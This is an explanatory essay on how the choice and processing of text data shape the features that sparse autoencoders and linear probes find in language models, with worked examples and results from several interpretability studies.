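# Choosing data for interpretability research, and how the choice shapes the features found

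## What activation data is and where selection enters

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between input and output. A network can have billions of parameters, and people can learn very little from the parameters alone, so researchers run the network on text or images and analyse the numbers it computes internally. Those numbers depend on the input as well as the network. Someone who runs a language model only on recipes records how it processes recipes, and must separately justify any claim about how it processes contracts, poems or computer code.

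Selection bias is a distortion in a finding caused by how the researcher chose the inputs. A pollster who calls only landlines has this problem, and calling more landlines does not fix it. The running example here is a researcher who wants to know whether a language model has an internal feature for legal language, but whose only corpus (body of text) is a collection of recipes.

### Activations and the residual stream

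A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector is the start of a running total for that token. Each layer in the model's stack takes its input from the total and adds its output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

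An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token of its input. In a vision model, a position in the image takes the place of the token. The input "Now reserve half of the sauce." has seven tokens if each word and the full stop make one token. Pythia-70M, a small public language model, has a residual stream of 512 numbers per token, so recording it at one layer for this input yields a table with seven rows and 512 columns. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, adds information from earlier tokens to each row. The row for "reserve" will therefore differ from the row for the same word in "the parties reserve all rights".

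Longer texts add rows, and the table soon becomes very large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues recorded about 7 million activations at one layer of Pythia-410M, using the first 10,000 entries of the Pile, a big public text collection. Each activation has 1,024 numbers, so the total is about seven billion.

Researchers look for directions in such a table, meaning particular combinations of columns, rather than reading it column by column. A single column has no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers use the word *feature* for a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction. There may be far more features than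 columns, since according to the superposition hypothesis a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as only a few are active at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether this hypothesis is true or merely useful, but much of current practice relies on it.

### Two ways to search the table

A researcher who has no list of features in advance usually turns to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few ingredients. Given an activation x, it computes a list of coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M and b are numbers that it learns and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. It then forms a reconstruction x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, in which each f is a learned direction. One unit of the autoencoder, with its coefficient and its direction, is a latent.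 All the directions together make up the dictionary. The separate word "latent" is worth keeping, because a latent is only a candidate for a feature of the model. Training searches for the values that minimise

L = (1/n) Σ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁ )

over the n activations in the table. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the coefficients and multiplies the sum by a constant α, which pushes most of them to zero. Cunningham and colleagues give the loss for a single activation; Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, write out the average for sparse coding, a close relative that solves for the coefficients directly. Some newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few coefficients.

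A linear probe suits a researcher who already has a property in mind. She collects texts, labels each one legal (z = 1) or not legal (z = 0), records an activation for each, and fits a weighted sum w·x + b that should come out high for legal text and low for the rest. The fit minimises

L = (1/m) Σ ℓ(w·x + b, z)

where m is the number of labelled activations and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the score departs from the label. The weights w are again a direction. If the probe also does well on examples that she held back from the fit, this suggests that the model's activations encode the property, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains. It does not follow that the model makes any use of it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, insists on that gap, and also writes the probe's performance explicitly as a function of the probing dataset as well as of the probe and the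 model.

Both objectives are averages over rows that somebody chose. Suppose that a share q of the activations comes from contracts and the remainder from recipes. Then

average loss = (1 − q) × (loss on recipes) + q × (loss on contracts)

When q is zero, the second part vanishes, so how well a dictionary reconstructs contracts has no effect on its score. The dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training will use them for concepts like pastry and oven temperatures. As q rises, using a latent for legal language eventually improves the score more than using it for another recipe concept, at a point that depends on how common the legal concept is. The best dictionary can therefore change even though the model stays the same. The best probe also depends on the data, since the weights that best distinguish contracts from recipes may not be the ones that best distinguish contracts from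 novels.

A larger sample does not solve this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) treats the data points as draws from a probability measure, and as the number of draws grows, the average converges to its expected value under that measure. Collecting ten million recipes therefore makes the estimate more precise only for recipes.

One result that Sharkey and colleagues cite gives a first impression of how large the effect is in practice. Makelov and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, with the reconstructions of sparse autoencoders. Performance fell by 10 per cent when the autoencoders had trained on task-specific data and by 40 per cent when they had trained on the full distribution of text. Whether this reliance on the training data counts as a bias depends on what researchers claim about the features. A dictionary of recipe features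 suits someone studying recipes, but presenting it as an inventory of the whole model is a problem. Sharkey and colleagues call the reliance undesirable because researchers had hoped that these methods would find the fundamental units of a network's computation.

### Four points of choice

The first choice is the text used to train the dictionary. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) compare some concepts that sparse autoencoders and similar methods learned from different material. News headlines yielded protests, economic inequality and cats. Congressional speeches yielded the debt ceiling, postal reform and North Dakota. A general corpus yielded the Byzantine Empire, rabbits and the symptoms of meningitis. Each list is easy to match to its source. But the studies also differed in model and method, so the lists illustrate the influence of the training text but don't measure it.

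A trained dictionary is a set of unlabeled directions, so researchers have to work out what each latent responds to. This also requires text, which can differ from the text used to train the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues followed a common automated procedure. They gave a language model passages on which a latent was active, had it write a description, and then had it use the description to predict how active the latent would be on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. One of the first five latents in their dictionary for an early layer was described as "legal terms and court case references" and scored only 0.19, compared with 0.57 for a latent that mostly tracked the number 5. If the language model had been shown only recipes, it would have been very unlikely to produce the legal description.

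For a probe, selection enters through the labelled examples. Sharkey and colleagues note that probing can find only concepts that researchers have defined precisely enough to build good data for, so it cannot reveal a feature nobody thought of. The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. If every legal text in the dataset is a contract and every other text is a recipe, a probe for legal text may succeed by detecting the absence of ingredients. Belinkov observed in 2021 that the effect of a probing dataset's size and composition was "not well studied".

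Researchers make the last choice of data when they look for a circuit, a subset of a model's components that they propose carries out a particular task. They pick a task and a set of prompts on which the model performs it, then intervene on components to see which ones matter. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard task in which the model reads that Alice and Bob went to the store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and has to supply "Bob". They ran the model on a variant with another name in Bob's place, copied selected parts of the resulting activations into the run on the original sentence, and measured how far the output moved towards the variant's output. They used fifty such examples to rank the latents.

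This technique, called patching, detects only what differs between the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of one prompt about the capital of France and another about the capital of Italy. Patching can locate the components that separate Paris from Rome, but not those that register that the answer is a city, because both answers are cities. Likewise, comparing two contract clauses that differ in a party's name doesn't show which components register that the text is a contract.

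One study can involve several of these choices, and the data can differ from one stage to the next. Cunningham and colleagues trained their dictionary on the Pile and then applied it to invented sentences about Alice and Bob. This design is sensible, but a failure at the second stage could come from a mismatch between the two kinds of text.

### Why a feature may be missing or misleading

Suppose the researcher with the recipes trains her dictionary and finds no latent for legal language. Sharkey and colleagues discuss this situation in general terms and offer several hypotheses, which attribute the absence to the model, the data or the method.

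The model may not represent the property, or may use different categories from the person studying it. Image models, for example, rely more on the texture of an elephant's hide than on its outline, so a search for an elephant-shape feature could correctly find nothing. A small language model might have a direction for formal prose in general but none for law. The absence would then be a true finding about the model, and changing the corpus would not alter it.

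A feature may also be missing because the data never activated it, even though the model has it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a small chat model, Kissane and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same layer, one on web text and one on chat conversations. The chat dictionary contained a fairly clean latent for refusing harmful requests, while the web-text dictionary had only a vaguer one for mentions of harm. Both dictionaries came from the same model, so the model cannot explain the difference. The only legal language in the recipe corpus might be "all rights reserved" at the foot of a page, from which we could expect at most a latent for copyright notices.

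Finally, the method can fail even when the model has the feature and the data contains it. The dictionary may be too small. According to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), an autoencoder may also use many latents to cover one curved structure in the activations, leaving fewer for rarer features. The features found also depend heavily on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares autoencoders that differ only in their seed, which sets the random starting values of a training run. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. Kissane and colleagues trained only one autoencoder per corpus, so chance could explain part of the contrast in their refusal result, as they acknowledge.

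A good reconstruction score does not rule out such failures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the amount of activation data and found that training for reconstruction needs much less than current large-scale practice uses, but that reproducible features were recovered reliably only with larger amounts. Reconstructions also lose information. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, across 113 classification tasks, classifiers using an autoencoder's latents did no better than classifiers using the model's own activations, and Peng and colleagues give this loss of information as one reason.

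These explanations call for different remedies, and the researcher can begin to tell them apart using some contracts. She can fit a probe at the same layer to separate contracts from other formal writing. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information and the first explanation becomes much less likely, though the model may not use that information. She can then retrain the dictionary, with several seeds, on text that includes contracts. If a legal latent now appears consistently across seeds, it was missing before because of the recipe data. If it still does not appear, she should suspect the method.

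Misleading latents are harder to notice than missing ones, because nothing prompts a researcher to look for another explanation. For example, a latent might be active on "reserve", "set aside" and "hold back" throughout the recipes, and a researcher would naturally describe it as "keeping food for later". On contracts, the same latent might be active wherever a party reserves a right. The model may have a single direction for withholding of any kind, or the autoencoder may have merged two directions into one. A researcher who had only the recipes could not tell which, and would have no reason to ask, because the description about food would score highly when tested on more recipes.

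## From text to a set of activation vectors

To turn a corpus into a dictionary, the researcher picks the text, formats it, cuts it to a fixed length, runs the model on it, records one layer's activations, discards some tokens, shuffles the rest and trains the dictionary. Each step affects which rows enter the table of activations, or how much each row counts, and so affects the average loss that training minimises.

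Three studies from 2026 show how much the methods for building a set of activations vary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how a few very large activations affect a dictionary. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained on activations averaged over passages instead of activations from single tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries trained on different amounts and selections of activations.

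| Study | Text | Amount | Longest context | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Tan | WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 5 million activations | 128 tokens | padding |
| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | FineWeb (web pages) | 5 to 500 million activations | 1,024 or 2,048 tokens | start-of-text tokens; activations over ten times a reference size |
| Wang and colleagues | the Pile (mixed sources) | 1 billion tokens | 512 tokens | padding |

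### Choosing, formatting and cutting the text

A dictionary trained on Wikipedia has little chance to learn anything specific to dialogue, recipes or computer code. Wikipedia was adequate for Delisle and Tan, who studied the size of activations more than their meaning. This limitation would matter a good deal to a researcher looking for legal language.

Text that recurs in a corpus counts once for every copy. If 10,000 recipes of 400 tokens each have the same 20-token copyright notice added, the notice supplies nearly 5 per cent of all activations, probably more than any ingredient, and latents that reconstruct its activations well will lower the loss. If the notice comes at the start of each recipe, its copies produce identical activations, because a typical language model computes each activation only from the tokens up to that point. Removing duplicate text from the corpus prevents this.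 Activations can also repeat during training. For each of 20,000 training steps, Delisle and Tan drew 4,096 activations at random from a store of 5 million, so each activation was used about 16 times on average.

The next step is to format the text for the model. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, takes plain text. A chat model takes text in a template, with special tokens that mark the start of each user and model turn. A researcher who gives a chat model plain web pages records no activations at those markers, and the resulting dictionary is unlikely to have latents for what the model computes there. With the template, the same few markers appear in every conversation and make up a large share of the data when conversations are short.

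The input to many models is also supposed to begin with a start-of-text token, which the software adds automatically and the researcher may never notice. Delisle and Tan ran Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with and without this token. The strongest direction accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the activations with the token and 9 per cent without it.

The researcher then cuts the text into contexts, the stretches that the model processes in one run. Delisle and Tan kept only the first 128 tokens of each entry, which favours openings over endings. Short contexts also exclude anything that arises only in long texts. For example, a contract clause on page twelve may depend on a definition on page two, and no 128-token context contains both. First tokens also become more common, supplying one activation vector in 128, compared with one in 2,048 when contexts are 2,048 tokens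 long.

Some pipelines join short documents to fill a long context. If a pie recipe follows a stew recipe, the activations for the pie recipe can carry information from the stew recipe unless the researcher blocks attention between the two. Wang and colleagues block attention between neighbouring passages and restart the position count at each one.

Finally, the researcher runs the model with its weights fixed and records the activations at one layer. The shape of the data can vary greatly between layers, even for the same text. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the strongest direction accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in the initial token vectors, 93 per cent at layers 3 to 5, and 6 per cent after the final normalisation step.

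### Massive activations and discarded tokens

That jump in the middle layers comes from massive activations, which are huge values that early layers write into a few columns at a few token positions, often the first. Later layers direct much of their attention to those tokens.

Squared error gives more weight to unusually long activation vectors. A vector a hundred times the usual length contributes about ten thousand times as much to the variance, so if one vector in a thousand is this long, it outweighs all the others together. Delisle and Tan measured the effect with principal component analysis. In the middle layers of ten language models, the first principal component, which is the direction along which the vectors vary most, accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance.

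An autoencoder can rebuild such a component in many ways. Suppose an activation has size a and lies entirely along the dominant direction v. One latent that points along v is enough. But two latents that point partly sideways also work:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. If each latent has the coefficient a / (2 cos θ), the components along u cancel and the sum is exactly a·v, so the error is zero for every choice of u and the angle θ. TopK autoencoders limit how many latents are active but do not penalise the size of the coefficients, so all these solutions are equally good under the training objective. Which one a training run reaches depends on its seed.

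The cancellation also makes these latents look important. Researchers often rank latents by setting each one to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen. With θ at 60 degrees, removing one of the two latents above leaves a squared error of a², the same as removing both. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Latents that cancel each other make up only about 1 per cent of a dictionary, but they do the most harm to studies that look only at the top of the ranking, as circuit studies often do.

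Reported reconstruction scores suffer as well. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

(unexplained share of everything else) ≈ (unexplained share overall) / (1 − w)

At w = 0.95, the error outside the dominant direction is therefore twenty times the reported error. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, left only 0.04 per cent of the total variance unexplained, but 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. The corresponding figures for DINOv2-base, a vision model, were 1.3 per cent and 34 per cent.

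Discarding the problem tokens works only for some models. Dropping the first position cut the dominant direction's share from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share fell only from 96 to 92 per cent, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it barely changed. Pythia and Qwen produce massive activations at other positions too.

Filtering by size removes unusually large activations wherever they occur, but the resulting dictionary reconstructs them poorly. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries after removing every activation more than ten times the median size. On ordinary tokens, the filtered GPT-2 dictionary did slightly better than the standard one. On all tokens, its squared error was about three and a half times the total variance, so always guessing the average activation would have been more accurate. When reconstructions replaced GPT-2's activations, the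 model's prediction loss was 4.11 with the standard dictionary and 5.32 with the filtered one. A filtered dictionary covers only ordinary tokens, so anyone who uses it has to apply the same filter.

Delisle and Tan propose a different repair, called bypass. They subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. This preserves the signal the model depends on and keeps every token in the data. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The recurrence rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, so bypass corrects the ranking without making dictionaries reproducible in general. A small penalty on coefficient size had a similar effect on the top 50. For existing dictionaries, researchers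 can leave latents aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking.

These results also explain why context length can distort a comparison. Delisle and Tan tested a public Pythia-160M dictionary on contexts of 128 tokens and again on contexts of 2,049. The unexplained variance rose from 2.4 to 11.9 per cent because the longer contexts contained fewer of the very large vectors, which are easy to reconstruct. Outside the dominant direction, the error fell slightly, from 19.4 to 17.8 per cent, so the rise does not show that the dictionary fails on long texts.

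### Shuffling and training

Activations from neighbouring tokens resemble one another, so training on them in reading order would pull the dictionary towards one document after another. Pipelines therefore collect activations from many texts in a buffer and draw each batch at random from it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* streamed web text through the model, drew batches of 2,048 activations from the buffer and refilled it with new text.

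A buffer mixes only the activations it holds at one time, and with contexts of 1,024 tokens, a million activations come from fewer than a thousand contexts. If a corpus puts all its recipes before its contracts, batches will contain only recipes for a long time, and the texts at the end may influence the finished dictionary more than those at the start. Shuffling the documents first avoids this.

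Training then usually weights every token equally, so longer documents get more weight. A contract of 2,000 tokens counts as much as twenty recipes of 100 tokens each.

### What public dictionaries inherit

Many researchers never run this pipeline, because they can download dictionaries that others have trained. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released a large suite for Google's Gemma 2 models, because the cost of training one had limited research outside companies. Each autoencoder trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for Gemma 3 and added transcoders, which learn to imitate part of the model's computation instead of rebuilding an activation. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers Llama-3.1-8B,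 and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers several of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Suite | Models | Where the dictionaries sit | Left out of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | all layers and sub-layers of 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | start, end and padding tokens |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | all layers and sub-layers | start, end and padding tokens |
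| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Base | all layers and sub-layers, 256 autoencoders | start, end and padding tokens |
| *Qwen-Scope* | several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | layer by layer | activations of extreme size |

The last column follows Delisle and Tan, who tested these dictionaries on Wikipedia text. They note that the Qwen suite comes without a stated cutoff for activation size, so they tried three cutoffs. At an early layer of Qwen3-8B, one dictionary left 102 per cent of the variance unexplained when they ran it on every token, and 24 per cent after they removed the largest 0.8 per cent of activations. Someone who downloads such a dictionary and applies it to whole texts will get meaningless output on a few tokens per text, and nothing will flag those tokens.

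Anyone who uses an existing dictionary also inherits the format of its training text. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries mainly on the base models and added some for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for comparison. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemma Scope 2 as a tool for studying, among other things, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model past its restrictions. A researcher doing such work should check whether a dictionary's training text included conversations, since chat text and web text can yield different latents.

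### Chunks of text in place of single tokens

All these methods use one activation per token. Wang and colleagues argue that this rewards an autoencoder for capturing wording and punctuation as much as meaning, because both help to reconstruct a single token's activation. Their example is a latent for backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. A latent that responds to the word "wait" will miss backtracking that is phrased differently, and will also respond to phrases like "wait by the door".

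They propose to divide text into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and to train on the average activation of each chunk:

μ = (1/L) Σ hₜ

where L is the number of tokens in the chunk and hₜ is the activation at token t. They tried three training targets. Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average that it received. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk in the same document, which the model processes separately. What the two passages share, such as their subject, helps with this prediction, while the exact wording of one passage helps much less. Joint-Chunk combines the two targets.

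Wang and colleagues compared the methods on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, giving each 65,536 latents and the same billion tokens. They sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary to estimate how many were meaningful. A latent passed if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a stable concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain the activity. In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8 per cent passed, compared with 17.2 per cent in a token-level dictionary. Mean-Chunk latents also detected 66 per cent of backtracking passages with the telltale words removed, while the token-level latents detected under 5 per cent. Cross-Chunk was best at finding the other half of a document when the halves had few words in common. It ranked the correct passage among its top five candidates 77 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the best token-level method.

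Part of this advantage comes from the choice of test. Most of the tasks concern the content of whole passages, so the token-level dictionaries' outputs had to be averaged across tokens. Averaging hides which word triggered a latent, so a researcher who wants to know what the model computes at the word "reserve" still needs activations from single tokens.

Chunking also changes the sample. A billion tokens yield only 2 to 31 million chunk averages, depending on chunk length. Each chunk counts once whatever its length, so a token in a 32-token chunk has sixteen times the influence of one in a 512-token chunk. The model also processes each chunk in isolation, so it can't interpret a contract clause using a definition from ten pages earlier.

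### How many activations, and which ones

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* takes the unit as given and examines how many activations training needs. The researchers used four kinds of autoencoder and one middle layer from each of three models, Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. The ReLU autoencoder uses the coefficient penalty described earlier. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold and sets coefficients below it to zero. BatchTopK keeps only the largest coefficients in a batch, here an average of 80 or 160 per activation. Matryoshka BatchTopK also arranges the latents in nested groups, and the smaller groups must reconstruct the activation without the other latents.

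The researchers kept 1, 5, 10 or 100 per cent of the new activations at each refill of the buffer, for totals of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million. The dictionary trained on all 500 million served as the reference.

They chose the smaller sets in two ways. Random sampling keeps a given fraction of the activations regardless of their values, so the sample has the same mix as the original stream, apart from chance. Farthest-point sampling aims for variety instead:

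1. Start with one activation.
2. For every activation not yet chosen, find the distance to the nearest chosen one.
3. Add the activation for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat until the sample is full.

Suppose a buffer holds 98 similar activations from pastry recipes and two very different ones from a licence notice. A random sample of ten includes at least one of the two about 19 per cent of the time. Farthest-point sampling takes one of them by its second pick. However, an activation that is far from the others does not always represent a rare concept, because long vectors also tend to lie far from the others.

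The measurements confirm that farthest-point sampling favours long vectors. For Gemma-2-2B, it raised the average length of the selected vectors by 28.8 per cent at 5 million activations, but by only 18.9 per cent at 50 million, where the sampler has to accept more ordinary activations. At 5 million, the increase was 33.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 23.7 per cent for Pythia-160M. Random sampling left the average length essentially unchanged at every budget.

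Random sampling gave better reconstructions than farthest-point sampling. The researchers replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well it still predicted the next token, on a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means no better than setting the activations to zero. For a BatchTopK dictionary of 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, random sampling scored 0.979 at 5 million activations and farthest-point sampling scored 0.951. The reference scored 0.987 with 100 times as much data, so 5 million randomly sampled activations were nearly enough by this measure.

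Farthest-point sampling scored higher on automated interpretability, the description test introduced earlier, in 79 per cent of matched comparisons. The margins were small. For Gemma-2-2B, the six average margins ranged from 0.006 to 0.027 on scores of roughly 0.65 to 0.89, and one was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Sparsity may also explain part of the advantage. In the BatchTopK example, about 51 latents were active per token after farthest-point sampling and about 80 after random sampling. Sparser dictionaries generally score higher on this test. Among the ReLU reference dictionaries with 16,384 latents, the score rose from 0.71 with about 1,290 active latents to 0.85 with 84. A fair comparison would use the same number of active latents for both sampling methods.

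In other tests, more data did not consistently improve the descriptions of latents or let researchers remove a concept more precisely by switching latents off.

### Matching latents one to one

Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well with different latents, so the researchers also checked whether the smaller runs found the same latents. Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires first matching the latents in one to those in the other.

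The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. If we match each latent to its most similar counterpart, several latents can share the same match. Hungarian matching avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A has cosines of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, while latent B has 0.85 with X and 0.1 with Y. Hungarian matching pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65, because pairing A with X and B with Y would total only 1.0.

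This method gives every latent a partner, even latents that have no real counterpart, so the researchers added a stricter test. Each latent has an encoder direction, which the autoencoder uses to detect it, and a decoder direction, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activation. The researchers matched the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a match as strict only if both had the same match with a cosine of at least 0.7. The comparison with the 500-million reference gave the following results for Gemma-2-2B.

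| Autoencoder | Activations | Both matchings agree | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.61% | 2.20% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.15% | 16.94% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.47% | 28.86% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.15% | 28.42% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.06% | 41.13% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.28% | 47.26% |

Reconstruction had nearly levelled off across this range, but strict matches were still rising. The other two models showed the same trend at lower levels. At 50 million activations under BatchTopK, strict matches were 18 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 15 per cent for Pythia-160M.

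Agreement on a partner is weak evidence by itself that two latents respond to the same thing. In one pair with moderate similarity, the small dictionary's latent responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner in the reference dictionary responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both latents responded to comparative adjectives.

It is hard to tell how low 28.86 per cent is, because *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares the smaller dictionaries with only a single reference. The natural baseline would be the match between two dictionaries trained on 500 million activations with different seeds. If those two also agreed on about 30 per cent of latents, the dictionary trained on 50 million activations would already be about as close to the reference as a second full-size run, but if they agreed on 80 per cent,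 it would be much further away. Other results don't settle the question. The seed comparison on Llama 3 8B described earlier found 30 per cent, while Delisle and Tan found 58 per cent for Gemma-2-2B with a looser rule that compares only decoder directions and lets latents share a partner.

The runs may not have been independent either. In two of the study's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries (2782, for example). With at least 16,384 latents, that would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. They probably started from the same ones, which would raise the match rates above what separate seeds would give.

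The amount of training is also unclear. The study says that the number of training steps was the same for every budget and that each selected activation was used only once. These claims conflict, because in batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 steps and 500 million fill about 244,000. Some of the low match rate at 5 million could therefore reflect shorter training.

The study also includes a theorem comparing a dictionary trained on all the activations with one trained on a fixed random fraction of them. It states that their features converge as the data grows if four conditions hold. Both runs must use the same objective and draw on the same population of activations. The average loss on each sample must approach the average over that population. Each run must come close to the best possible solution for its sample. Finally, the features must be identifiable, meaning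 that every dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains the same directions, apart from their order, and any clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

Identifiability is the hardest condition to meet, and more data cannot satisfy it. The sideways latents that rebuild a massive activation violate it, because infinitely many different pairs of latents achieve zero error. The theorem also doesn't cover farthest-point sampling, which selects activations by their values, so the two runs no longer train on data from the same population.

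## Why common concepts get features and rare ones often do not

A dictionary almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has features, so some features get no latent. The simplest explanation for why these are mostly rare is that a rare feature contributes little to the average loss.

### What a latent is worth

Suppose that a dedicated latent lowers the loss by d each time its concept appears, and that the concept appears in a share p of the activations. Over the whole table of activations, the latent then lowers the average loss by

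value of a latent = p × d

A dictionary with room for N latents reaches the lowest loss when they go to the N concepts with the highest products.

For example, suppose a recipe corpus has three concepts: heat in 10 per cent of the activations, pastry in 1 per cent and legal language in 0.1 per cent. If d is 1 for each concept and the dictionary has two latents, the avoidable loss equals the frequency of the concept left out.

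| Concepts with a latent | Avoidable loss, original corpus | Avoidable loss, resampled corpus |
|---|---|---|
| heat and pastry | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| heat and legal language | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| pastry and legal language | 0.100 | 0.100 |

On the original corpus, the best choice is heat and pastry. For the last column, the researcher has included every activation with legal language 50 times, which raises the frequency of legal language to 4.8 per cent. If the concepts occur independently, heat and pastry stay at 10 and 1 per cent, because they are as common among the copied activations as among the rest. Legal language now gets the latent that pastry had, although pastry is as common as before and the model is the same. Including each legal-language activation 11 times would have been enough to cause this change.

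*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* derives the same rule more formally. The average loss is Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of latents that serve feature i and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when the feature appears. If each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, L is 1 without a latent and λ with one, where λ is the sparsity penalty. The saving d is then 1 − λ for every feature, so a dictionary of N latents ends up with the N most common features, and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones.

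The rule depends on several assumptions and changes when they fail. One is that d is the same for all concepts. Squared error grows with the square of a vector's length, so if the model represents legal language with a vector four times as long as the one for pastry, d is 16 and the product is 0.016, which is more than pastry's 0.01. The massive activations described earlier are an extreme case. A common concept can also go without a latent if the model represents it with a very short vector.

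Another assumption is that one latent is enough for each concept. This can fail for the curved structures mentioned earlier, where extra latents keep improving the reconstruction. If a second latent for heat lowered the loss by only 0.05 per appearance, it would still lower the average loss by 0.005, five times as much as a first latent for legal language. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* includes a simulation in which extra latents keep improving the reconstruction only for the most common feature. In that simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered just 3 million features.

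It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way. In tests on synthetic spheres, autoencoders could use at least ten thousand latents on a single feature before the loss stopped falling. But when the feature's strength also varied, which is probably more realistic, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension.

The rule also assumes that concepts occur independently and that training finds the best dictionary. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the sections below on learning speed and co-occurrence discuss them.

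### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) made the first large measurement of how a concept's frequency relates to whether it gets a feature. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They chose concepts that vary widely in frequency, with a single unambiguous word for each.

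To look for a latent, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that named the concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote a description of each latent from examples, and a human rater decided whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. A latent described as "mid-20th century physicists" would not count as one for Richard Feynman, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the dictionary's training data. This slightly overcounts words like "lead", which is both an element and a verb.

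Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that were rare or absent did not. The frequency at which a concept became likely to have a latent was similar in all four categories. This frequency fell as the dictionaries grew, in line with the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

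| Latents | Dead | Live | One over the live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

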